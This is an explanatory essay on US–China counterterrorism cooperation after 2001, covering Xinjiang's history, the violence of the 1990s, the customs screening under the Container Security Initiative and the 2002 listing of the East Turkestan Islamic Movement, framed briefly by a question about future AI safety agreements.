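# US–China counterterrorism cooperation after 9/11, Beijing's use of it against Uyghurs, and the question it raises for AI safety agreements

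## Xinjiang and US–China relations before September 2001

After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001, Washington and Beijing began to work together against terrorism. They shared intelligence, American customs officers went to Chinese ports to help check shipping containers, and in 2002 both governments treated a small militant group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), as a terrorist organisation. Its members were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of northwest China who speak a Turkic language. Critics say Beijing then used the shared threat as cover for repressing Uyghurs in general, while Beijing's defenders say the threat was real. In September 2026 the same two governments agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and a shared idea of "AI safety" might be stretched in the way critics say "terrorism" was.

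Much of the dispute depends on how much violence there was in the Uyghur region before 2001, who committed it, and what Chinese officials called it at the time.

### A region with two names

Xinjiang is three times the size of France. Millward (2004), in *Violent separatism in Xinjiang*, puts its population at nearly 20 million, including some 9 million Uyghurs and over a million Kazakhs. Older American documents use the spelling "Uighurs". Xinjiang means "new frontier" or "new dominion" in Chinese. Many Uyghurs and supporters of independence call the region East Turkestan, so the choice of name tends to reveal the speaker's politics.

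The Qing, the Manchu dynasty that ruled China until 1911, conquered the region in the 1750s but held it loosely. A warlord based in Kashgar ruled it for a decade from 1866, and the Qing made it a province only in 1884, after reconquering it. Warlords took over again when the dynasty fell.

Local leaders twice set up their own state in the next decades. Intellectuals founded the first East Turkestan Republic in 1933, but it fell the following year to armies of Hui (Chinese-speaking Muslims). The second began in 1944 in three western districts, with Soviet backing and its capital at Ghulja (Yining in Chinese). By 1949 the Communists were winning the Chinese civil war. Stalin, who did not much want a Muslim nationalist state next to his own Central Asian republics, pressed the republic's leaders to negotiate with the Communists. That August their plane crashed on the way to Beijing, killing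 everyone aboard, and Human Rights Watch notes that the circumstances aroused wide suspicion. Chinese troops occupied the region within months, and in 1955 Beijing named it the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region.

Scholars still argue over how to describe this history. In *The War on the Uyghurs* (2020), which Charles Dunst has reviewed, the Central Asia specialist Sean Roberts calls it colonial from the Qing conquest to the present. In a 2022 review of the book, Alpermann accepts most of Roberts's analysis but objects to his phrase "Uyghur homeland" for the whole region, since Uyghurs were the main inhabitants only of the south and nobody called them Uyghurs before the early twentieth century.

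### Migration and grievances

*U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan 2010), a report for the US Congress, cites Chinese census data showing that the Han, China's ethnic majority, made up 6% of Xinjiang's population in 1953 and about 40% by 2003. According to Human Rights Watch, the Han share had already reached 41.5% when Mao died in 1976, then slipped to 37.5% by the end of the 1980s. It rose again in the 1990s, when Beijing offered land and economic incentives and about 1.2 million people moved in. The Uyghur protests of the 1990s took place during this second rise.

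Many of the earlier settlers came through the Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that farms, does construction work, and runs its own police, courts and prisons. It answers to Beijing, not to the regional government.

Amnesty International's *Gross Violations of Human Rights in the Xinjiang Uighur Autonomous Region* (1999) collected the complaints of the period. Han workers got most of the jobs in the new oil fields. Some Uyghur farmers had to sell their crops to state agencies below the market price. Birth-control officials pressed minority couples to have fewer children than the law allowed them, and there were reports of forced abortions.

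The authorities loosened and then tightened controls on religion, as they did with migration. From the late 1970s they let mosques reopen and let Muslims travel abroad to study, but by the end of the 1980s they feared that Islam would become a rallying point for nationalists. They closed mosques and Koranic schools and barred government employees from practising their faith.

Many Uyghurs feared that migration was overwhelming their language and traditions. The authorities were also suspicious of Uyghur language and culture. They banned the books of Turghun Almas, a historian who described a longer and more independent Uyghur past than the official history did, and in 1996 they ordered schools to remove from textbooks anything that might inspire "ethnic separatism".

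Autonomy was supposed to give Uyghurs some say over all this, but Han officials held almost all the senior posts in the Communist Party, which made the decisions. According to a study from the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, the autonomy system itself was a principal source of the unrest, more so than foreign intrigue or any tradition of violence.

### Baren, Strike Hard and Ghulja

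In April 1990 protests and rioting, reportedly led by an Islamic nationalist group, broke out in Baren, a township near Kashgar, and many people died. Human Rights Watch calls this the turning point in Beijing's policy. Moscow had just lost its eastern European satellites, and Chinese leaders feared that newly independent Central Asian states across the border would inspire the Uyghurs and perhaps help them. They responded by increasing migration to Xinjiang, investing heavily in oil and gas, and tightening control of religion.

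Scattered violence followed. Rodríguez-Merino's doctoral thesis, *The Terroristization of Xinjiang* (2019), sorts it by type. Bombs went off in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 1992. Attackers killed police officers, Party officials and clerics who worked with the state. In Khotan in 1995, a crowd stormed government offices after a popular imam disappeared. Police had reportedly arrested him.

In March 1996 the Party leadership circulated an internal directive, Document No. 7, which named "national separatism and illegal religious activity" as the main threats to Xinjiang's stability. It called for tighter control of mosques, a covert network of informants in the south, more Han officials, and pressure on neighbouring states to rein in Uyghur exiles. That year the government also launched "Strike Hard", a nationwide anti-crime campaign of mass arrests and harsh sentences. It led to thousands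 of executions, the most since 1983. In Xinjiang and Tibet the authorities combined it with a political campaign against "separatists" and detained members of unofficial religious classes along with ordinary criminal suspects.

Violence in Xinjiang grew after the directive, and Rodríguez-Merino suggests that the crackdown may have caused the violence it was meant to prevent. The order of events fits that explanation, but it would also fit the possibility that the Party saw trouble coming and acted in advance.

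Ghulja best supports the first reading. In 1994 young Uyghurs there revived the *meshrep*, a traditional gathering with music, poetry and talk, to fight drug abuse among young people. The city agreed, the idea spread, and by one estimate the region soon had some 400 *meshrep* groups. In 1995 the authorities detained the movement's leader and banned the gatherings.

On the morning of 5 February 1997, after police had arrested Uyghurs during Ramadan, several hundred young people marched through the town shouting religious slogans and calling for equal treatment. According to unofficial accounts gathered by Amnesty International, the march stayed peaceful for about two hours, until armed police stopped it and began making arrests. In the sporadic protests and rioting that followed, Uyghur rioters attacked police, Han residents and shops, and security forces reportedly fired on protesters and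 bystanders. Former detainees and others said that police or soldiers hosed hundreds of prisoners with icy water in freezing weather, and that some then lost fingers or feet to frostbite. Estimates of the number of people arrested over the next two weeks range from 3,000 to more than 5,000.

Nobody has established how many people died. Chinese officials said ten, Human Rights Watch gives nine as a conservative figure, and the CACI Analyst (2000), a journal on Central Asia, gave a range of ten to 300. Because troops had sealed the city for two weeks, the higher figures are hard to confirm or rule out.

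On 25 February 1997, bombs exploded on three buses in Urumqi, killing nine people and seriously wounding 68. Two more bombs failed to go off. Three months later, China executed eight Uyghurs for the attack. Dillon's *Ethnic, Religious and Political Conflict on China's Northwestern Borders* (1997) called the February events the most spectacular disturbances among Uyghurs since 1949. Human Rights Watch describes the bus bombings as the only known occasion in recent decades when Uyghur activists attacked civilians indiscriminately. This seems to overlook the 1992 Urumqi bombings, which Rodríguez-Merino puts in the same category.

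Uyghurs were also blamed for other attacks with less reason. Many people blamed them for the bombing of a Beijing bus on 7 March, and the CACI Analyst still did three years later. Rodríguez-Merino lists the bombing among several explosions for which Uyghurs were first suspected and later cleared. Disgruntled workers and others with private grudges set off bombs all over China in those years.

In August 1998 an armed group attacked two prisons near Ghulja and killed nine guards. Violence then declined. Human Rights Watch quotes Millward, who found no large-scale incident after early 1998 and none after the bus bombs that targeted civilians.

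### What officials called it

For most of this period Chinese officials spoke of "counterrevolutionary" activity, "separatism" and "splittism" rather than terrorism. They called Baren a "counterrevolutionary rebellion". When a court sentenced the 1992 Urumqi bombers in 1995, state media blamed a "counter-revolutionary" group and did not use the word "terrorist", although the attack would fit almost any definition of terrorism.

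Officials gradually began using the word "terrorist" from about 1995, at first with some care. The regional government's spokesman described the Ghulja riot as "beating, looting and destruction". Wang Lequan, the Party secretary of Xinjiang, called the bus bombs "typical terrorist activity" and expressly distinguished them from the events in Ghulja. This distinction was sensible, but it lasted only about two months, and by April officials were calling the Ghulja rioters "violent terrorists" too. In the meantime, the national legislature had revised the criminal code, replacing crimes of "counter-revolution" with crimes of "endangering state security" and adding offences for members of a "terrorist organisation", a term the law did not define.

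Even so, terrorism remained a minor theme. Kan records that in April 1998 an official journal said China had no terrorist organisations and that no international terrorist group had penetrated the country. The government's defence white paper that year did not mention terrorism. In early 1999, RFE/RL's *China* (1999) cited an official newspaper on the arrest of several hundred Uyghur activists the year before, still on charges of "separatist activities".

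On 1 September 2001, ten days before the 9/11 attacks, Wang told reporters in Urumqi, "Xinjiang is not a place of terror." Amnesty International's *China's Anti-Terrorism Legislation and Repression in the Xinjiang Uighur Autonomous Region* (2002) contrasted that statement with the very different claims officials made a few weeks later, and critics of Beijing have cited the contrast ever since. The statement should carry somewhat less weight because Wang was speaking after the opening of a trade fair, where a regional leader has every reason to sound calm, and Document No. 7 had privately described a much worse situation. But the danger that document put first was separatism and unauthorised religion, so it does not establish a terrorist threat either.

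### The three evil forces

Beijing came to call separatism, extremism and terrorism the "three evil forces", a phrase that came out of its diplomacy with Central Asia. From 1996 China met regularly with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, a group known as the Shanghai Five, and used the meetings to get promises that its neighbours would not shelter Uyghur separatists. In March 2001 the chairman of Xinjiang's government vowed to crack down on "three forces": "splittists, religious extremists and terrorist groups". On 15 June the five states and Uzbekistan founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body, and signed a treaty against the same three.

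The treaty, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *The Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism*, is narrower on paper than the slogan. Terrorism means an act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, or to cause major damage, for the purpose of intimidating the population, violating public security or forcing the hand of a government. Extremism means seizing or keeping power by violence, or violently changing the constitution. Separatism means an act intended to violate a state's territorial integrity or break it up "in a violent manner", though the English wording leaves it unclear whether the violence has to go with both halves. (Only the Chinese and Russian texts are authoritative.)

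However, these definitions do not affect any national law that uses the terms more broadly. A member can therefore treat peaceful advocacy of independence as separatism at home and still describe its policy in the language of the treaty. Members must also make all three offences extraditable, and their courts may not acquit on political, ethnic or religious grounds alone. The one real limit is that a state may refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law. The treaty came into force on 29 March 2003, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

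### Who, by whom and for what

Separatism is a political goal, while terrorism is a violent method that can also serve other goals. A person can want an independent East Turkestan without ever using violence. The main complaint against Beijing is that grouping the two together makes it easy to treat evidence of separatism as evidence of terrorism.

Deciding what counts as terrorism is harder, because there is no generally accepted definition, and UN talks on a comprehensive treaty had stalled over this question. Most definitions depend on who the victims were, who attacked them, and why, and these details matter a great deal in Xinjiang.

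Roberts, as Dunst reports, defines terrorism as politically motivated violence that deliberately targets civilians. The Urumqi bus bombs fit that definition. He sees the 1998 prison attacks, whose victims were armed agents of the state, as closer to guerrilla warfare, along with most Uyghur violence. Alpermann objects that Roberts counts murdered imams who had cooperated with the Party as representatives of the state, and so leaves out much of the bloodshed of the 1990s. The objection seems right, because an unarmed imam is a civilian in the ordinary sense even if the Party approves his sermons.

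The American government used a wider definition of terrorism. Executive Order 13224, which President George W. Bush signed in September 2001 to freeze terrorists' assets, covers violent acts that appear intended to intimidate a population or to influence a government by intimidation. The victims need not be civilians, so the killing of a police chief could count as terrorism.

In practice, governments apply the label "terrorist" only to groups and individuals outside the state. The security forces' shooting in Ghulja therefore falls under human-rights law, however many people it killed.

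The motive attributed to an attack can change years later. In 1993 a bomb exploded at a state company in Kashgar, and reports at the time blamed peasants angry about taxes. In 2002 the Chinese government listed the same explosion as terrorism.

### Washington and Beijing in early 2001

China and the United States were not yet cooperating on any of this. When Bush took office in January 2001, the director of the CIA briefed him that China was one of the three main concerns for American security. On 1 April an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese F-8 fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. The same month Bush approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims.

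Before September 2001, the United States and China had argued over Xinjiang as a human-rights issue. In 1999 police in Urumqi arrested Rebiya Kadeer, a prominent Uyghur businesswoman, on her way to meet an analyst from the Congressional Research Service. She was charged with passing intelligence abroad because she had mailed local newspapers, and she was still in prison in September 2001. In January 2001 the CIA director's list of threats included terrorism and China as separate items.

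## What the two governments did together after September 2001

On the night of 11 September 2001, President Bush told his National Security Council that the attacks offered a "great opportunity" to engage Russia and China. Chinese President Jiang Zemin sent Bush condolences the same day and reportedly promised in a phone call on 12 September to help fight terrorism. Also on 12 September, China voted with the rest of the UN Security Council for Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks. On 28 September it voted for Resolution 1373, which obliges all states to deny terrorists shelter and freeze their funds.

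China could have vetoed either resolution, so its votes mattered to Washington. But Beijing was wary of what the Americans might do next. On 18 September, by China's account, Jiang told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that a war on terrorism required conclusive evidence, specific targets and a role for the Security Council. Two days later Beijing offered "unconditional support". Kan notes that early commentary in China's official media blamed the attacks partly on American foreign policy.

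Some observers also gave China credit for Pakistan's decision to side with the United States, though the most China can have done was not to object. Pakistan had close ties with Beijing, but its president, Pervez Musharraf, agreed on 13 September to fight alongside the Americans, five days before he met a Chinese envoy.

Bush first met Jiang in Shanghai in October 2001. He called China an important partner and warned that the war on terrorism "must never be an excuse to persecute minorities". He visited Beijing in February 2002. That October, eighteen months after the two countries had argued over a captured American aircrew, he received Jiang at his Texas ranch and said the two countries were "allies" against terrorism.

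China also helped pay to rebuild Afghanistan. It first pledged $1 million and some goods at a conference in Tokyo in January 2002. Three days later, Jiang promised the interim Afghan leader, Hamid Karzai, another $150 million over four to five years. In 2010 China's foreign minister put the grants since 2002 at $132 million, not counting cancelled debts.

### Intelligence, money and the FBI

Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan visited Washington on 20 and 21 September 2001. Secretary of State Colin Powell indicated that the talks had covered sharing intelligence but not military cooperation. Chinese counterterrorism experts came for a first meeting on 25 September, and an American team went to Beijing for a second round in December.

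At the end of that round, on 6 December, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Francis Taylor, announced that the two sides had agreed to consult twice a year and set up a working group on terrorist finance. China would also give "positive consideration" to a long-standing American request to post an FBI legal attaché (an agent who deals with the local police) at the embassy in Beijing.

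The two governments acted on these promises fairly quickly. China approved the FBI office in February 2002, the finance group met at the US Treasury in late May, and the attaché arrived in September. Washington also listed ETIM as a terrorist organisation in August 2002, and the next month it reportedly let Chinese interrogators question Uyghur prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

Most of what passed through these channels is secret, so the public record covers meetings much more than results. In June 2007, almost five years after the attaché arrived, Thomas Fuentes, the FBI's head of international operations, visited Beijing. He said that he wanted "more information" on terrorism and that the bureau was still assessing whether China's claims about its terrorist threat were valid. Either the Chinese police had not shared the evidence behind their claims or that evidence had not persuaded the Americans.

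The contacts continued anyway. In 2009 the head of Chinese military intelligence, Major General Yang Hui, reportedly met the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency in Washington. He used the visit partly to complain about alleged terrorist ties among Uyghurs and about a press leak about a Chinese submarine that had followed an American aircraft carrier.

### How container screening works

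Outsiders can examine the two governments' cooperation in ports most closely. American officials feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear or radiological weapon in a shipping container, which they thought unlikely but potentially disastrous. In a 2002 exercise run by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the discovery of "dirty bombs" in containers led the players to close every American seaport for twelve days, at an estimated cost of $58 billion.

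US Customs launched the Container Security Initiative (CSI) in January 2002 to find terrorist weapons hidden in shipping containers before the containers left port. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the initiative's procedure in *Container Security* (2005).

1. The shipping line sends American customs a list of its cargo 24 hours before loading.
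2. A computer program, the Automated Targeting System, applies a set of weighted rules to the data and gives each shipment a risk score.
3. American officers stationed at the foreign port review the score together with the shipping documents, intelligence and anything the local customs service tells them. They let low-risk containers go and research the others further.
4. If a container still looks dangerous, they ask the host country's customs officers to inspect it.
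5. The host's officers scan it with X-rays or gamma rays and check it for radiation. If the image looks odd, the two sides discuss whether to open the container.

American officers have no legal power to inspect anything in a foreign port. The host government can refuse a request if it thinks the container is harmless, and sometimes the container is already on the ship. In either case the Americans mark it for inspection on arrival in the United States, which would be too late to keep a bomb out of an American port if the container held one.

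Their last resort is to order the shipping line not to unload the container in the United States. GAO reported that customs had issued six such orders by early 2005. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *An Assessment of U.S. Efforts to Secure the Global Supply Chain* (2006) adds that customs had used the orders only against carriers that broke the 24-hour rule, never for a security reason.

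The programme's agreements are not legally binding either, so it depended heavily on each host's willingness to act on American requests.

### Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong

Shanghai and Shenzhen were among the 20 foreign ports that Washington first wanted in the Container Security Initiative (CSI). Bush and Jiang agreed in principle at Bush's Texas ranch in October 2002, and the two customs chiefs signed a declaration in Beijing on 29 July 2003, as Marine Link's *China Joins CSI* (2003) reported. Washington discussed an agreement with Taiwan for Kaohsiung, the last of the 20 ports, only after that.

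The Container Security Initiative (CSI) took almost two more years to start work in China. Shanghai became the 36th CSI port in April 2005, according to the American customs announcement reprinted in *Shanghai Joins Container Security Initiative* (2005). Shenzhen became the 37th that June, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Container Security Initiative Port of Shenzhen, China, is Operational* (2005). The deal was reciprocal on paper, as China Daily's *Terror threat spawns co-operation* (2005) reported that member countries could send their own officers to major American ports to check cargo bound for their countries.

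Hong Kong, which has its own customs service, had moved much faster. It signed in September 2002 and began operating on 12 May 2003, according to *Remarks by Commissioner Robert C. Bonner* (2003), a speech by the American customs chief. Kan, drawing on interviews with the American teams in both cities, describes Hong Kong's customs officers as more cooperative and efficient than Shanghai's.

The Senate subcommittee's staff found much the same contrast between Hong Kong and Shanghai. They called the relationship in Hong Kong "exceptionally positive", and Hong Kong customs had built a system that linked American cargo data to its own. The American team in Shanghai worked 40 minutes from the port. Officers there told the staff that they sometimes could not attend scans and did not see the images until the ship had left.

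Chinese obstruction does not fully explain this, because American officers in Singapore and in Le Havre, France, described the same treatment. The Le Havre team was also based 40 minutes from its port, and French customs carried out only 45% of the inspections the Americans requested, compared with 76% in Japan and nearly all in Britain. The subcommittee gave no equivalent figure for China.

Good relations did not close every gap in container security, either. In January 2005, 32 Chinese migrants climbed out of a container in Los Angeles, and 29 more did so in April. Smugglers had loaded both groups at Shekou, a port in Shenzhen, and both containers had passed through Hong Kong, where the Container Security Initiative (CSI) had been running for well over a year. CSI looks for terrorism rather than people-smuggling, so it had not quite failed at its own task, but the subcommittee's staff concluded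 that terrorists could use the same route.

### What the audits found

GAO's first figures cover the period up to September 2004, before the mainland Chinese ports joined. American teams had reviewed only 65% of the shipments passing through CSI ports, mostly for lack of staff. In Hong Kong the figure was 30%, because US customs had posted eight reviewers there instead of the 21 in its own staffing model. Host countries inspected 72% of the containers that the Americans referred to them and refused outright in only 1% of cases.

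The Senate subcommittee thought the bigger problem came earlier, when American officers chose which shipments to have inspected. In 2005 the computer flagged 143,853 shipments as high-risk, but the officers asked for inspections of fewer than half of them. Customs officials blamed fatigue, lack of time and their own distrust of the scoring system.

By the time of GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008), the programme had improved a good deal. It covered 58 ports, and American officers were reviewing all the cargo. In fiscal year 2007 host countries inspected almost 137,000 containers, about 96% of those requested. That was just over 1% of the more than 10 million containers that reached the United States that year, though the programme had never aimed to inspect them all.

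GAO also looked more closely at 18 ports, but did not say which ports had which problems. At six, the host barred American officers from watching scans or seeing the images. At nine, the Americans had little contact with their counterparts or got little useful information from them. Restrictions like Shanghai's were therefore common in the programme.

Inspectors had found no weapon of mass destruction in any container by 2006. This is weak evidence about whether CSI worked, since there may have been none to find. The scanners might also have missed a weapon, because customs had set no minimum standard for the equipment host countries used.

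### Radiation detectors

In November 2005 the two governments signed a second port agreement, under the Megaports Initiative. This American programme supplied foreign ports with equipment to detect nuclear and other radioactive material in cargo, wherever the cargo was going. According to Xinhua's *China, US start Megaports Initiative pilot project* (2011), technical talks on the agreement's 11 annexes lasted from February 2006 to May 2007, and a pilot project at Shanghai's Yangshan port did not begin until December 2011, six years after the signing.

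The pilot had 18 sets of detectors and a control centre, according to The Maritime Executive's *China and U.S. Launch Radiation Detection System at Shanghai Port* (2011). The programme was behind elsewhere too. GAO found that the United States had finished 42 of 100 planned projects by August 2012 and had spent about $850 million by the end of 2011.

China would accept only limited screening of cargo. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States by 2012. According to an American diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Shanghai customs officials welcomed the Container Security Initiative (CSI) but "resolutely" opposed scanning every container. American business representatives in the region also opposed it and said the Chinese would probably see it as protectionism.

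### Afghanistan and the American bases

China took no part in the war in Afghanistan. In April 2002 General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, and Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, separately confirmed that China had provided no bases, staging areas or overflight rights. Washington had not asked for any. They also said that China's intelligence was not specific enough, particularly compared with what the Philippines, Singapore and Malaysia supplied. In June the Pentagon's list of 50 countries contributing to the war on terrorism did not include China.

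Some Americans did not want Chinese military help. In December 2001 Senator Bob Smith and Representative Dana Rohrabacher wrote to the defence secretary that China was a poor prospect for counterterrorism cooperation, because it repressed people at home in the name of fighting terrorism and supplied technology to states that sponsored terrorism.

The war also worried Beijing, which had long feared encirclement, because it brought American troops to Central Asia. The United States had forces in Uzbekistan and an air base in Kyrgyzstan, both members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. On 5 July 2005 the organisation's leaders, including China's, called for a deadline to end the coalition's "temporary" use of bases in member countries, arguing that the major fighting in Afghanistan was over.

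The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Richard Myers, accused China and Russia of trying to bully the Central Asian states. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied that the Americans wanted to meddle in the region permanently. American forces left Uzbekistan that year but kept the base in Kyrgyzstan. So China was using an organisation that was supposed to fight terrorism to ask the United States to leave the region from which American forces were fighting al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Beijing probably saw no contradiction, because it wanted the terrorists defeated without a permanent American army on its western border.

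From 2007 American officials complained about Chinese-made weapons turning up in Afghanistan. Some may have dated from the 1980s, when China armed the Afghans fighting the Soviet Union, and Washington blamed Iran for passing weapons on. In 2009 the Americans proposed sending non-combat supplies to Afghanistan through China, but nothing had come of it by mid-2010.

### Equipment for the Olympics

After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Congress banned exports of arms and police equipment to China. The president can waive the ban, and Bush did so twice in January 2002. One waiver allowed the export of a bomb-disposal unit to Shanghai's fire department, and the other allowed the export of equipment to clean up chemical weapons that Japan had left in China in the Second World War.

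At a hearing in February 2008, before the Beijing Olympics, Representative Sander Levin, who chaired a congressional commission on human rights in China, worried that the Chinese police would keep surveillance technology after the Games and use it to monitor activists, religious believers and ethnic minorities.

The Bush administration reportedly later approved exports of sensitive equipment and expertise to Chinese security forces, including the military. The exports, which the State Department said needed no waiver, included devices to detect explosives and radiation. The Energy Department also sent a team trained to find radiological bombs. In June Bush issued a temporary waiver that let athletes bring guns for the shooting events and American film crews bring cameras with military gyroscopes. The guns and cameras had to be taken home afterwards.

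The items on this list are not the kind that Levin described, since a radiation detector, for example, is of little use for following a dissident. His concern was still reasonable, because the public accounts do not cover everything that Washington approved, and over 200 American and other foreign companies had already shown their products at China's first counterterrorism equipment fair in 2005. China was also selective about help. The Pentagon said in 2006 that it might assist with Olympic security, as it had in Athens in 2004, but a year later an official told Congress that China had not accepted.

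### "Unprecedented" or "limited"?

In December 2002 James Kelly, the State Department's top official for East Asia, said the two countries were sharing counterterrorism information "to an unprecedented extent but making judgments independently". Kan (2005) called the cooperation "limited" in *U.S.-China Counter-Terrorism Cooperation* and again in her longer report five years later.

Both descriptions can be true. Kelly was comparing the cooperation with the past, when there had been little of it, while Kan was comparing it with what Washington might have hoped for and what other countries gave. Kelly was also defending the policy in public, and he was talking about how much information the two sides shared, whereas Franks and Blair had complained about how useful the information was.

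Information sharing might have improved between their remarks in April and his in December, since the FBI attaché arrived in that time, but later comments give little sign that any improvement lasted. In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, said that after "a good start" the two countries could do more together, and Fuentes was still asking for information in 2007. Kan's verdict therefore looks more accurate.

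The main benefit was probably political. Kan argues that the campaign against terrorism helped to stabilise relations after the bad spring of 2001, even if it did not transform them. In early 2002 Powell praised China for its diplomatic support. China's defence white paper of 2000 had criticised the United States by name. The December 2002 paper did not, but the white papers of 2004 and 2006 named the United States again. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, had told Congress in February 2002 that the attacks had not changed "the fundamentals" of China's approach.

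### After 2010

President Obama called for "continued" intelligence-sharing in July 2009, while urging China to respect its minorities. Over the next decade the political side of the cooperation dwindled to talks and small projects, but the customs work lasted better. According to CBRNE Central, the Americans eventually handed the detectors at Yangshan over to Chinese customs, which promised to run and maintain them.

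Talks on terrorism continued too. The State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2015* says that cooperation "remained limited", although the two countries had started a technical workshop on improvised bombs and were consulting more about foreign fighters and terrorist funding. *Ideological Differences Limit U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (World Politics Review, 2016) reports that Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, discussed terrorism with officials in Beijing in July 2016.

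Jeffrey Payne of the Near East South Asia Center for Strategic Studies writes in *Why U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation Falters* that none of this produced a joint plan. He thought the two governments had generally parallel interests in stopping violent extremists, but failed to agree because each would have lost more by cooperating than it stood to gain.

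## The American listing of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, 2002 to 2020

Francis Taylor announced regular counterterrorism talks at a press conference in Beijing on 6 December 2001, where he also disagreed with his hosts about the Uyghurs. He confirmed that American forces had captured Muslims from northwest China who were fighting with the Taliban. But he said the United States did not consider "the East Turkestan organization" to be terrorist, according to *Chinese separatists captured* (2001), a Reuters report in Dawn. McDonald (2001), covering the event for the Associated Press, quoted him as saying that the region's economic and social problems "should be resolved politically".

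Eight months later the State Department listed ETIM, a Uyghur group, as a terrorist organization. This did not completely reverse Taylor's position, because he seems to have been talking about the independence movement in general, and a government can consider a movement legitimate but one small group within it terrorist. But Washington already knew in December that some Uyghurs had fought for the Taliban, so something else must have changed by August. Officials and critics disagree about what it was.

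### From talks to listing

In January 2002 the Chinese government published a report that blamed ETIM and other "East Turkestan" groups for attacks in the 1990s and linked them to Osama bin Laden. According to Pan (2002) in the *Washington Post*, Beijing pressed Washington for months to list ETIM. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage also said the two governments had discussed it for several months.

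Armitage signed the listing on 19 August 2002. The notice in the Federal Register (2002), the American government's official gazette, contains no facts about the group. It consists of little more than the legal formula that ETIM "has committed, or poses a significant risk of committing" acts of terrorism that threaten American citizens or the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States.

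Armitage made the news public in Beijing a week later, on 26 August. According to the State Department's transcript, *Armitage Says U.S. Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* (2002), he brought up ETIM in answer to a general question about counterterrorism, not in his opening statement, and said the Chinese had noted the American decision "with satisfaction". When a reporter asked whether the United States would support putting ETIM on a terrorist list, he replied that it had done so several days before.

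Another reporter pointed out that officials in Xinjiang allowed no independence movement, even a peaceful one, and asked what was left for people who wanted independence if Washington now classed violent movements as terrorism. Armitage did not really answer the question, but said he had told the Chinese they must respect minority rights, particularly those of the Uyghurs.

In Washington that day, the department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, refused to say what ETIM had done to be listed, citing the kind of information involved. A reporter asked whether China was now entitled to crack down on the group. Boucher said the United States did not "give permission" and that China should fight terrorists while respecting human rights, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Dept. Daily Press Briefing for August 26* (2002).

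The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added ETIM to its list of blocked organisations on 3 September 2002 (*SDGT Designation*, 2002). The United States, China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan also jointly asked the UN Security Council to list the group. The council's sanctions committee did so on 11 September 2002, the first anniversary of the attacks on New York and Washington.

### Four different lists

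Governments and newspapers often talk about "the terrorist list", but four separate lists matter here, and they have different effects.

| List | What it does | ETIM's place on it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13224 | Freezes assets within American reach and forbids Americans to deal with the group | Listed August 2002 |
| UN 1267 list | Obliges all UN member states to freeze the group's assets | Listed September 2002 |
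| Terrorist Exclusion List | Keeps members and supporters out of the United States, but freezes nothing | Listed from 2004 to 2020 |
| Foreign Terrorist Organization list | Makes it a crime to give the group material support, among other penalties | Never listed |

The executive order governs only transactions that involve the United States. Boucher pointed out that this includes many international payments, since they pass through New York. Armitage hoped the listing would dry up ETIM's funds, as he believed a similar American step had dried up those of the Tamil Tigers, the separatist guerrillas in Sri Lanka. Neither man identified any ETIM money in the United States.

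The best-known of the four is the Foreign Terrorist Organization list, which included al-Qaeda, Hamas and Hezbollah. Boucher said in August 2002 that this list required a different review and that the department had made no decision about ETIM. The department never added the group. At a June 2009 hearing of his subcommittee, published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Exploring the Nature of Uighur Nationalism* (2009), Representative Bill Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why. He said that if ETIM endangered the United States, it belonged on the list with the other groups.

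The formula Armitage signed requires some threat to American interests, so Delahunt went a little too far in arguing that a group could fall under the executive order without threatening the United States or its citizens. But a threat to American foreign policy is enough, and Armitage could have signed the formula without concluding that ETIM endangered any Americans.

Many people have confused the American terrorist lists, including Armitage, who spoke in Beijing of "the foreign terrorist list". Glaser (2002) wrote in *Playing up the Positive On the Eve of the Crawford Summit* that ETIM later became a Foreign Terrorist Organization, which it did not. The mistake makes the American judgement of ETIM sound harsher than it was.

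### The reasons officials gave

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Press Statement on the UN Designation of The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*, issued the day after the UN listing, set out the public case against ETIM. It said that al-Qaeda and the Taliban had paid for many members' training in Afghanistan, and that American and allied forces had captured ETIM militants fighting alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban there. Some of this came from Russian and Hong Kong newspapers, though officials may have cited them because they could not publish intelligence.

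The Treasury's casualty figures are harder to defend. It said that "elements" of ETIM had reportedly committed over 200 acts of terrorism between 1990 and 2001, killing at least 162 people and injuring more than 440. At the 2009 hearing, Delahunt displayed this statement next to the Chinese report of January 2002, which gave the same totals for "East Turkestan terrorist forces" in general. The Treasury had attributed China's count for all these groups to ETIM alone. Kan notes that no group calling itself ETIM had claimed any of the violence of the 1990s. When a Chinese spokesman first named ETIM, in November 2001, he did not blame it for any of those attacks.

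The United Nations committee's reasons for the listing, written several years after it, have a similar problem. The committee cites four incidents from 1998 and 1999 (an explosion at a railway warehouse, an armed robbery, another explosion and a violent struggle during an arrest) and attributes 140 deaths to "these incidents". The total probably covers many more attacks, since Millward found no large-scale violence in Xinjiang after early 1998.

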